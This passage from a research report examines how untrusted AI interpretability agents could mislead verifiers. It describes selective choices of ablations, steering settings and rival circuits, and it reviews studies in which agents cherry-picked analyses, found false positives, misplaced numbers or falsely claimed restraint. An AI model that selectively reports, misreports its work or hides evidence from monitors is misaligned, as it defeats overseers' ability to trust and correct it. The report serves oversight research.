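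The effect of the layer is harder to judge from this comparison, because Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every method that acts at a single layer. That layer is near the end of the smaller model and about halfway through the larger one. Patching results suggest that location can matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a direction that represents the position of the names, their best direction changed the answer in about 11% of cases just before the layer 8 attention heads and about 69% at the end of that layer. An agent that tries ten strengths at each of 26 layers has 260 results to choose from, and more if it also chooses the prompts.

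Steering also works much better on some prompts than on others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering that worked on average could still be unreliable, because the size of its effect varied from question to question. Earlier research had found that on some questions steering has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. An agent could leave those out and report only the questions on which steering worked. Braun found that steering was less reliable when the training examples pointed in different directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped along the steering vector. A verifier could ask for evidence of both warning signs.

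An agent can also choose which examples to build the vector from. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied enough to obscure the differences between styles of training prompt. An agent could build many vectors from small samples and keep the best. The tests covered one model and only multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not carry over to open-ended text. Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (2025) retested several steering methods on 36 models from 14 families. In several families, the methods brought no improvement or made results worse, even after considerable tuning.

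A report that measures only the target behavior can miss damage elsewhere. Yang and colleagues built their steering vectors with English data and then steered the smaller Gemma model on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the simplest method, which subtracts one average activation from another, the target concept gained 0.31 points on a two-point scale both in English and in the other languages. But relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.61 points in the other languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. Of the 13 methods, including the baselines, 11 reduced relevance more in the new languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

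Leaving out side effects can also change which method looks best. Some recent steering methods beat prompting on an earlier benchmark that measures the target concept, relevance and fluency. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, no steering method had a stronger target effect than their main prompting baseline without doing more damage.

### Several explanations that all pass

An agent may not need to choose a favorable setting, because several incompatible explanations can pass the same test under the same settings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that learns XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

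They searched it in two ways. In the first, they tried every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they then looked for every way to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from the algorithm. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might hold the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if patching those neurons always changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including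 some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches contradict one another about which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

Suppose an untrusted agent finds two circuits that pass every test, and one of them runs through a component that the developer could easily monitor. The agent can report only the other one. This is easier to conceal than the 140 failures in the 200-prompt example, because the agent has no failed experiments to leave out and its evidence will hold up in an exact rerun and perhaps on fresh prompts. To notice the omission, the verifier would have to know that the other circuit exists, and testing the reported circuit more thoroughly might not reveal it.

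Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity or sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They doubt that using one more neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. They also point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network; a developer deciding which component to monitor needs to know more.

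It is unclear how far results from these tiny networks apply to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are much wider than these networks but also learn far more than four tasks, and nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model to see which effect is larger.

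Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, though the part they searched was still tiny. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain even one valid circuit.

Researchers also hold language model circuits to a looser standard. The published circuit for the Mary sentence scored 87% on its original test, and lowering the passing score for any given network can only increase the number of explanations that pass. The small networks prove that an explanation can pass these tests without being unique. They don't show how many alternatives a typical explanation of a language model has, but an agent needs only one to have a choice of which explanation to report.

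### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A result supports a causal claim only under assumptions that the result does not test. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behavior being studied. The example from Makelov and colleagues violates the second assumption.

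Lin and Liu audited how often interpretability papers state such assumptions. In a first sample of ten papers, a single coder found none with a section on them, though six discussed them in part. No paper ran a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Five papers used a performance score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more did so partly.

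For a second sample of 30 papers, two coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They again recorded no dedicated section, but this is weak evidence because abstracts would rarely mention one. They judged that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed on 77% of papers for this question, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers in the first sample deliberately, and do not present either set of counts as a rate for the whole field.

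The audit still matters to a verifier, because an agent that didn't state its assumptions would look normal beside these papers. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and number its assumptions. They also want authors to test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. A verifier could require the same of an agent.

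### What to ask the agent to disclose

Most of the choices above leave a trace that a verifier can request.

| Choice | Effect on the result | Disclosure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation value, unit and token positions | The same circuit scores above 100% or below 0% | Scores under several standard ablations |
| Order of averaging | Percentages worked out per prompt give higher scores | The formula and the score for every prompt |
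| Ablating a head alone | Backup heads can hide about 70% of its effect | Joint ablation of the head and its likely backups |
| Pair of inputs for a patch | A component looks idle if the pair does not vary what it handles | Both inputs, what differs between them, and results for other pairs |
| Direction of a patch | A component matters in one direction and not in the other | Results in both directions |
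| Metric | One patch gives a 46.7% shift or 4.2% changed answers | Several metrics from the same runs |
| Patching a subspace | A direction controls the output although the model may not use it | A patch of the whole component and an ablation of the subspace |
| Flexibility of the search | A flexible search finds rules the model does not follow | The type of transformation, and its results on a deliberately false rule |
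| Steering layer and strength | Stronger steering brings more side effects | Results for every layer and strength tried |
| Steering prompts and training examples | Steering works on some questions and does nothing or backfires on others | The effect on every prompt, and results for vectors built from other samples |
| Side effects measured | A vector seems to transfer perfectly while relevance and fluency fall | Scores for relevance, fluency and unrelated tasks |
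| Which passing explanation to report | Incompatible explanations all score 100% | The search procedure and every rival that passed |
| Assumptions behind a causal claim | A high score stands in for causal evidence | A numbered list of assumptions, with a test of at least one |

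## How often AI agents select the results they report

An agent that could choose its ablation method or steering strength to suit a conclusion might still choose fairly. Most measurements of how often agents select their results come from data analysis, where the choices are similar. An analyst chooses which variables to use, which people to include and which statistical model to fit, much as an interpretability agent chooses prompts, components and metrics.

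### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four questions that divide human researchers: how immigration affects public support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph in the agent's instructions that stated a belief and then asked for a rigorous analysis. No persona told the agent to reach a particular result.

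The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. Each combination of choices it tried is called a specification. After 100 specifications, the agent picked one to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, for a total of 160 reports. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

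Agents with opposing personas reported different conclusions on all four questions, often opposite ones. On immigration, agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with the anti-immigration persona tended to find that it lowers it. Their average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. The gap between the two camps was 2.8 points among 42 human research teams that had analyzed the same survey, so the agents reproduced 72% of it, calculated from the unrounded figures.

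Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The gap between the personas fell to 0.8 points but did not disappear, so the agents' choices alone were enough to produce opposing conclusions.

Few of the reports contained obvious mistakes. A reviewer agent running on GPT-5.4 read a summary of each reported analysis and judged whether it had an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. The agent passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with no significant difference between personas. Three human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics answered the same question about each analysis in a sample of 40. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of these (78%).

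These pass rates are somewhat generous. Another AI agent had already checked the statistical inference in each report and repaired it where necessary, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. But stricter reviewers would still have seen only the reported specification. They could have checked it for errors, but they couldn't have told that the agent had picked it from a hundred.

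### What the agents ran and what they reported

The experiment recorded all 100 specifications, so Miao and colleagues could see where the bias came in. An agent may run analyses that tend to favor its belief, which they call exploration. It may also report an analysis that favors its belief more than the others it ran, which they call selection. They measured both by the gap between opposing personas:

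exploration = gap in round 10 − gap in round 1

selection = gap in the final reports − gap in round 10

In round 1, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. The gap between their results widened in later rounds, and widened again when the agents chose what to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

The agents' written reasoning shows how an agent's beliefs can affect which analyses it tries. Two agents got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate, and planned models that would control for those differences. Both responses are defensible, but only the agent whose beliefs conflicted with the estimate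 looked for a reason to doubt it.

Some choices consistently favored one side. Specifications that counted all immigrants living in a country usually gave negative estimates, while those that counted new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds that an agent counted new arrivals were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration persona as with the anti-immigration one. Miao and colleagues found that agents also used the options that suited their persona more often across the other choices.

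A verifier needs different evidence to detect each kind of bias. In the 200-prompt example, the agent reported only 20 of its 60 successes, which a complete record of its experiments would expose. If the agent had instead drawn all 200 prompts from a topic on which the head happens to matter, even a complete record would be slanted.

### Whether a stated belief is enough

The persona effect may not apply to current models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reran the immigration experiment with the original prompts on a corrected version of the data. The table shows how many agents reported a significant result that matched their persona. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level.

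| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result | Average z-statistic, anti minus pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original experiment | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rerun | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | none | none | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | none | none | 0.2 |

Gunsilius and colleagues read the −4.2 off a graph by Miao and colleagues, who report −5.7 in their text. By either figure, the effect with Sonnet 4.6 was large compared with the gap of −0.6 among human teams. It disappeared with the two newer models.

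Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found that a researcher's stated belief had little effect. They used the same survey to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs each of Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on GPT-5.5. When told that the researchers believed the hypothesis and favored tougher immigration laws, the agents changed some of their methods, but their estimates hardly changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three. Chance could easily explain both differences.

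An explicit instruction had a much larger effect on Claude Code. Alizadeh and colleagues told both agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that aligned most closely with the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex supported it in five of 20, up from three.

Yet Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share that were negative and significant rose from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Claude Code ran about the same mix of favorable and unfavorable analyses as before but drew a different conclusion from them. In Miao and colleagues' terms, the instruction worked mostly through selection and very little through exploration.

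Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the rule for deciding whether the results supported the hypothesis. Without the instruction, half of its conclusions cited a rule from its plan, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the instruction, two of 20 did. Twelve of its plans contained no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support for the hypothesis. It loosened a rule or a threshold in only three runs.

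Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked for selection, so the 90% figure measures compliance and is weak evidence of what Claude Code would do unprompted. It does show that an agent can reverse its verdict without changing any numbers. A verifier who reran the regressions would confirm the estimates but still not know why the agent had decided that they supported the hypothesis.

### Significant findings in data with no effects

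The newer models that ignored their personas did select results when someone asked for a striking one. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment program that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial randomly assigned half of its 2,000 participants to the program and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, twice each. The researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and encouraged it to explore the data. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

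The agents reported a significant result far more often than the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance:

| Model | Significant findings on data with no effects |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

If the tests were independent, trying each of the 18 measurements once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time, and reaching 98% would take about 76 tests. The agents could run that many because they could also vary the subgroup and the control variables. When Opus, Sonnet and Sol reported significant findings, they typically counted more than 300 tests.

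The result also held for real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published experiments and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added a treatment that never took place. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these 102 datasets.

The individual tests were sound. In another version of the simulation, the program did raise employment, and Luna again chose what to report. Gunsilius and colleagues then ran the analyses it had chosen on new datasets in which the program had no effect. The analyses gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid test should. The false findings in the first simulation therefore came from the choice of test, and checking the test itself would not have revealed them.

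The agents disclosed some of their searching. Opus, Sonnet and Sol nearly always corrected their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, and Luna did so for 58% of them. But none of the four gave the corrected p-value as its headline result. Depending on the model, they included it in the report's opening for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, and 31% to 85% of openings gave no concrete reason for doubt.

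A verifier would often have found a warning by reading to the end, but usually not by reading only the opening. A program that receives only short summaries, as in the study by Haklay and colleagues, would usually miss the warning too.

These rates apply to agents under mild pressure to find something, and they might be lower for a neutral request. But a developer who asks an interpretability agent to find the mechanism behind a behavior applies similar pressure, because the request assumes that a mechanism exists.

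### Agents that claimed restraint

An agent's account of how it chose a result can be wrong. In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues posed to GPT-6-Luna as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a policy brief with "the most compelling finding" in the survey data. Luna ran the same regression on six questions about welfare. After the first regression, it called running the others a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But it then chose the question on government responsibility for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate".

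Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna 1,000 times on random subsets of the countries to find out whether the results had influenced this choice. In half of the reruns, the original analysis gave a p-value at least as low as it had on the full data. Luna chose that analysis again in 15.8% of these reruns, compared with 6.4% of the half where the p-value was higher. Luna was therefore more likely to choose the analysis when it looked significant, despite its note to the contrary.

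The estimate Luna reported did not favor its client, a pro-immigration think tank, though, because it linked more immigration to less support for welfare. Luna made the same choice in 13 of 20 further runs with this request and in 11 of 20 with an anti-immigration version. It was selecting for a clear result, seemingly regardless of which side the result helped.

On a different task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the restraint it claimed. The data came from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants, which compared employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues asked the agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Sonnet declined to lead with that finding, writing that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

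In reruns, Sonnet was no more likely to choose its original analysis when the result looked favorable. It mentioned the original study in 19% of its logs, so it might have been relying on its memory of that study, but disguising the data hardly changed its behavior. Luna was more likely to choose its original analysis on this task when the result looked favorable, doing so in 12.6% of favorable reruns and 7.2% of the others.

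Sonnet did not report results selectively on the restaurant data, but it reported significant findings in 74% of the trials with no effect. A verifier who had watched it work on the restaurant data would have had no reason to expect this.

### Selection in AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for selection in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research from first idea to finished paper. Each system uses a language model to score its candidate experiments and decide which to develop or report.

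Machine learning researchers normally choose between methods using training data and a separate validation set, and set aside a test set for one final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on all three sets. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score, and let the system choose again. A system that ignored the test set would have made the same choices as before.

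After the reversal, both systems picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores less often. Agent Laboratory's rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2's fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but it did so in 49% of trials once that candidate had the best test score. A paper based on such a choice reports a real test score that overstates how well the method would do on new data.

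Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately chose flattering metrics. They offered the systems two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to examples with many shapes and the other to examples with many colors. Then they corrupted some test labels so that one version was lower. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When the instructions listed the color version first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The order of the list explains these choices better than a preference for higher scores does. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both versions, and sometimes replaced them with measures of its own.

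The systems also left out facts that a reader would need. In two of 20 runs of Agent Laboratory and five of 20 of The AI Scientist v2, the system tested its method on part of the data or on data it had made up, and the papers did not always mention this. Some of these runs reported 100% accuracy, although Luo and colleagues had mislabeled so much of the real test data that an honest test could not have exceeded 70% or 80%. In one case, Agent Laboratory's log gave faster training or prototyping as the reason for not using the full real data, so a shortcut taken for convenience can mislead readers as badly as deliberate deception.

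More recent agents have shown some awareness that they were selecting results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

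### Selection and false statements

Agents' reports also mislead in ways other than selective presentation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest had no source in the files.

A misplaced number is false for the experiment it is attached to, so a verifier could catch it by rerunning that experiment. Searching the agent's files for the number would usually miss the error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced values.

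*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts nine models under pressure during tasks that use tools, found that some agents left known limitations out of their reports and others falsely claimed to have completed work that had failed. Such falsification was the most common kind of deception for most of the models. Exact reruns are therefore still worthwhile, but an agent that expects them has a reason to switch to omission, and *AgentDecept* was not designed to measure whether agents do this.

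### Evidence from interpretability agents

The evidence on interpretability itself consists of individual cases. The clearest is the acronym circuit that Bai and colleagues checked with MechEvalAgent. The agent being evaluated used only the first 20 examples, which lowered its own score from 0.72 to 0.66, and its report did not mention leaving out the rest. All three MechEvalAgent runs found the discrepancy, while the human expert who reviewed the same project reported no problem. The report would have looked the same if the agent had searched for the 20 best examples, although taking the first 20 would be a poor way to cheat because an example's position in the list has nothing to do with its result.

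In a project on how models process instructions in several languages, an agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron. A human reviewer found that the figure came from a single translation task, when it should have been the average over the full task. This is closer to selective presentation, although there is no evidence that the agent picked translation because of its result.

Other agents drew favorable conclusions that their own results contradicted. One wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the Mary sentence, when the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name. Another claimed a circuit was important, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Bai and colleagues conclude that research agents often report positive results on weak evidence. These two agents were more likely too optimistic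 than trying to hide something, since they left the damaging numbers where a reviewer could find them.

In 2024, MAIA's developers reported that the agent, which ran experiments on the components of vision models, sometimes showed confirmation bias, a behavior related to selective reporting. Later agents that check other agents' work have the same weakness. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges the tools to verify results for themselves, then added one false note that appeared to come from an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges had gathered decisive evidence. Sometimes a judge stopped investigating at the first sign that agreed with the note. An AI verifier that reads an interpretability agent's conclusion before running its own checks could make the same mistake.

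No published experiment appears to have tested an interpretability agent that has a motive to mislead and reports only true results. Bai and colleagues did not give their agents a motive, and the agents that had a persona or a client analyzed surveys and trials. Research on deception in interpretability usually treats the agent as the investigator. Barez and colleagues, for example, suggest that a target model should have difficulty hiding deception from a sufficiently capable agent with good tools, but this helps a developer only if the agent reports what it finds.

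The persona experiment would be fairly easy to adapt to interpretability. Researchers could ask agents whether a certain attention head controls refusal in a target model, giving half of them a reason to say yes and half a reason to say no. They would record every ablation and patch, discard any report that failed an exact rerun, and measure how much the remaining reports disagreed. The disagreement could be larger than in the survey data, because an interpretability agent can keep writing new prompts, while the survey analysts had a fixed set of respondents.

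## Fixing the analysis before the results are known

In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent saw the results of 100 specifications before it picked one to report. An agent that had to name its specification before seeing any results could not have picked it for its result. *Preregistration* means writing down the hypothesis, the method and the analysis in a time-stamped document before collecting any data. Readers can later compare the report with that document.

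With a plan, the verifier also knows which results ought to exist. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models an analyst, such as a drug manufacturer, who chooses which statistics to report to a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The decision-maker can't check whether the analyst reported selectively. If their interests conflict, many desirable decision rules are impossible unless the analyst sends a message before seeing the data. For hypothesis tests, the best rule is for the analyst to register a valid test in advance and for the decision-maker to assume the worst about every statistic the analyst leaves out. Milgrom's skeptical buyer reasons the same way about missing data, and the verifier can use the registered number of prompts to work out how much is missing.

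### A plan for the 200-prompt claim

A short plan for testing whether the attention head in the 200-prompt example is the target model's general mechanism for refusing could look like this:

| Item | What the plan states |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Ablating the named head removes the refusal on more than 80% of the harmful requests that the model normally refuses |
| Population of prompts | A fixed collection of 5,000 refused requests on many topics, from which the verifier draws 200 at random after the agent files the plan |
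| Ablation type | Replace the head's output at every token with its average over 1,000 harmless requests |
| Metric | The number of prompts on which the altered model gives a coherent answer, as judged by a named classifier; nonsense counts as a failure |
| Threshold | 170 or more successes support the claim |
| Result against the claim | 150 or fewer successes count against it, and anything in between leaves it undecided |
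| Reporting | The agent reports all 200 outcomes |

The two cutoffs keep the risk of error low. If the head worked on exactly 80% of the requests, the test would give 170 or more successes about 4% of the time and 150 or fewer about 5% of the time. The head in the example works on about 30% of prompts, so it would get roughly 60 successes and clearly fail.

An ablation can damage the model so badly that it stops refusing and also stops answering. Without the rule about nonsense, an agent could count that damage as success.

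### What else a plan has to fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes preregistering studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects, for instance in economic games. It lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until the desired result appears. Most of the list also applies to interpretability, where the target model is the subject and the agent is the investigator.

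| Category | Examples of choices | Relevance to interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection (5 choices) | Model version, temperature | High: these settings can affect whether the target model refuses |
| Scaffolding and environment (5) | Memory, tools, number of agents | Low, unless the target model itself works as an agent |
| Prompt engineering (5) | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions | High, except for the choice of retrieved documents |
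| Experimental design (3) | Tasks, test items, number of samples | High: an agent can choose a topic on which its head matters |
| Response processing (4) | Parsing rules, retries, handling of refusals | High: the definition of a refusal can decide the outcome |
| Analysis (6) | Outcome measure, averaging, exclusions | High: the order of averaging alone can change a circuit's score |
| Reporting (3) | Selective reporting, undisclosed pilots, hypotheses written after the results | High |

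The list omits the choices specific to interpretability, so a plan would also have to fix the component, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of a patch, and the layer and strength of steering.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. The models' anchoring scores ranged from below zero to above 1, while people's scores usually lie between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

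Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers list every variant they intend to test and report all of them. They also give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the number of prompts and models they tried while developing the study.

Vaccaro defends preregistration even for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, where some economists say it makes little sense. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes selective reporting worse, because researchers can search through many versions of an experiment without anyone noticing. The same is true of ablations, since an agent can run thousands of them.

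### How well it has worked among human researchers

A stricter form of preregistration is the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and matched 193 other preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered.

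*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examined a registry of study plans in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to almost every one. Researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. *The Uptake of Preregistration* examined preregistration in sports science.

| Comparison | Support for hypotheses with a plan | Support without one |
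|---|---|---|
| Registered reports, psychology | 44% | 96% |
| Plans reviewed by a registry, parapsychology | 16% | 47% |
| Plans without such review, psychology | about 68% | about 68% |
| Preregistered studies, sports science | about 45% | about 56% |

The differences were largest where someone had reviewed the plan. Parapsychology is a useful test because psychic abilities probably don't exist, so most of its significant results are probably false positives. The 16% rate with reviewed plans is still well above the 5% that chance alone should produce. Wiseman and Watt note that other flaws in the experiments could explain positive results, and that researchers never reported the results of some registered studies.

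None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister. Those who submit a registered report may be testing more doubtful hypotheses, which would lower their success rate even if the format had no effect.

Some economics trials are registered with a detailed analysis plan and others without one, so the two groups can be compared. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers on randomized trials. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials before the trials ended, but only 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues looked for an excess of results just past the significance threshold, a sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses to reach it.

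Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, the share of results near the 5% threshold that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower with an analysis plan than without one. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely as other results to be published with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one.

This evidence for detailed plans is weaker than it looks. Trials with a plan did better than registered trials without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. The researchers in their sample who wrote plans mostly did so by choice, whereas an untrusted agent would be required to write one.

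A plan also does little to prevent selective reporting unless someone compares it with the report. About a third of the estimates in the registered economics papers used outcomes that the registration did not mention. In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier audits and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies changed, dropped or added a primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Many of the audits did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change.

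In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) treated any openly declared change as correct reporting. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The trials' researchers left out almost half of their planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

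Checking a trial took one to seven hours. A program could compare an interpretability agent's report with its plan much faster if the plan used fixed fields like those in the example. But someone would also have to check that the agent's code followed the plan.

### The case against preregistration

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers need to know how an analysis compares with other reasonable analyses, but a plan only shows how it differs from what the researcher originally intended. If a researcher planned test A and used test B, readers need to know whether B is a good test. They can judge that from a clear justification, open data and code, and checks that the conclusion holds under other methods.

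Rubin makes the same argument about selective reporting. In one example, a researcher tests 20 colors of jelly beans, finds a link to acne only for green, and claims that jelly beans of any color are linked to acne. Anyone who opens the published data will see the results for the other 19 colors. The researcher could delete those results, but Rubin calls that fraud and points out that a fraudulent researcher could also write the plan after seeing the results.

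This argument works much better for a fixed dataset than for an untrusted interpretability agent. The agent in the 200-prompt example created its data by running the model, and it can publish only the 20 prompts it kept, without altering any file. Checks with other methods don't help much if the agent also chooses which checks to show. Vaccaro adds that open code makes only the final version of an experiment reproducible and leaves busy reviewers to search for the versions that failed. Rubin accepts that a plan can be useful when researchers don't provide enough of the other kind of openness.

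Two of Rubin's objections still apply. A dishonest agent can write its plan after seeing the results, and registering a weak test does not make the test stronger.

### When the agent may already know the result

A plan restricts an agent only if the agent chooses the test before it knows the result. Even honest researchers find it hard to prove that they didn't know. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their study after collecting the test statistics. They say they had not yet analyzed the data, but they call the study exploratory because they can't prove this.

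An interpretability agent could learn the result beforehand from unrecorded pilot experiments that take little compute. For example, it might find that the head it is studying matters mainly for requests about weapons, and then register a test on a collection full of such requests. The test would pass even on newly drawn prompts, because they would come from the same skewed collection. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilots, but the verifier can't rely on an untrusted agent to do so truthfully.

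The remedy is to control access to the target model. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, a separate program already carried out all 6,382 of the agent's requests. Such a program could keep a run log, attach the earlier runs to each new plan, and withhold the test prompts until the agent has filed a plan. This works only if the agent can't get the model elsewhere. Anyone can download GPT-2 Small, so an agent with its own computing power could run unlogged pilots on it.

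Controlled access doesn't help if the agent already has information about how the model works. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, besides reciting the circuit for the Mary sentence, could infer the answers for some other circuits from superficial cues. A copy of the target model might have even more information. Such an agent could register a favorable test without running a pilot.

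The verifier can deal with this by writing the plan or amending the agent's draft. The agent states its claim, and the verifier then chooses the population of prompts, the ablation and the metric. The agent's knowledge matters less if it can't use it to choose the test. In the weapons example, a verifier who saw that the claim was about harmful requests in general would ask for tests on other topics. But the verifier has to know enough about the subject to spot a slanted plan, and the agent can still word its claim to suit what it knows.

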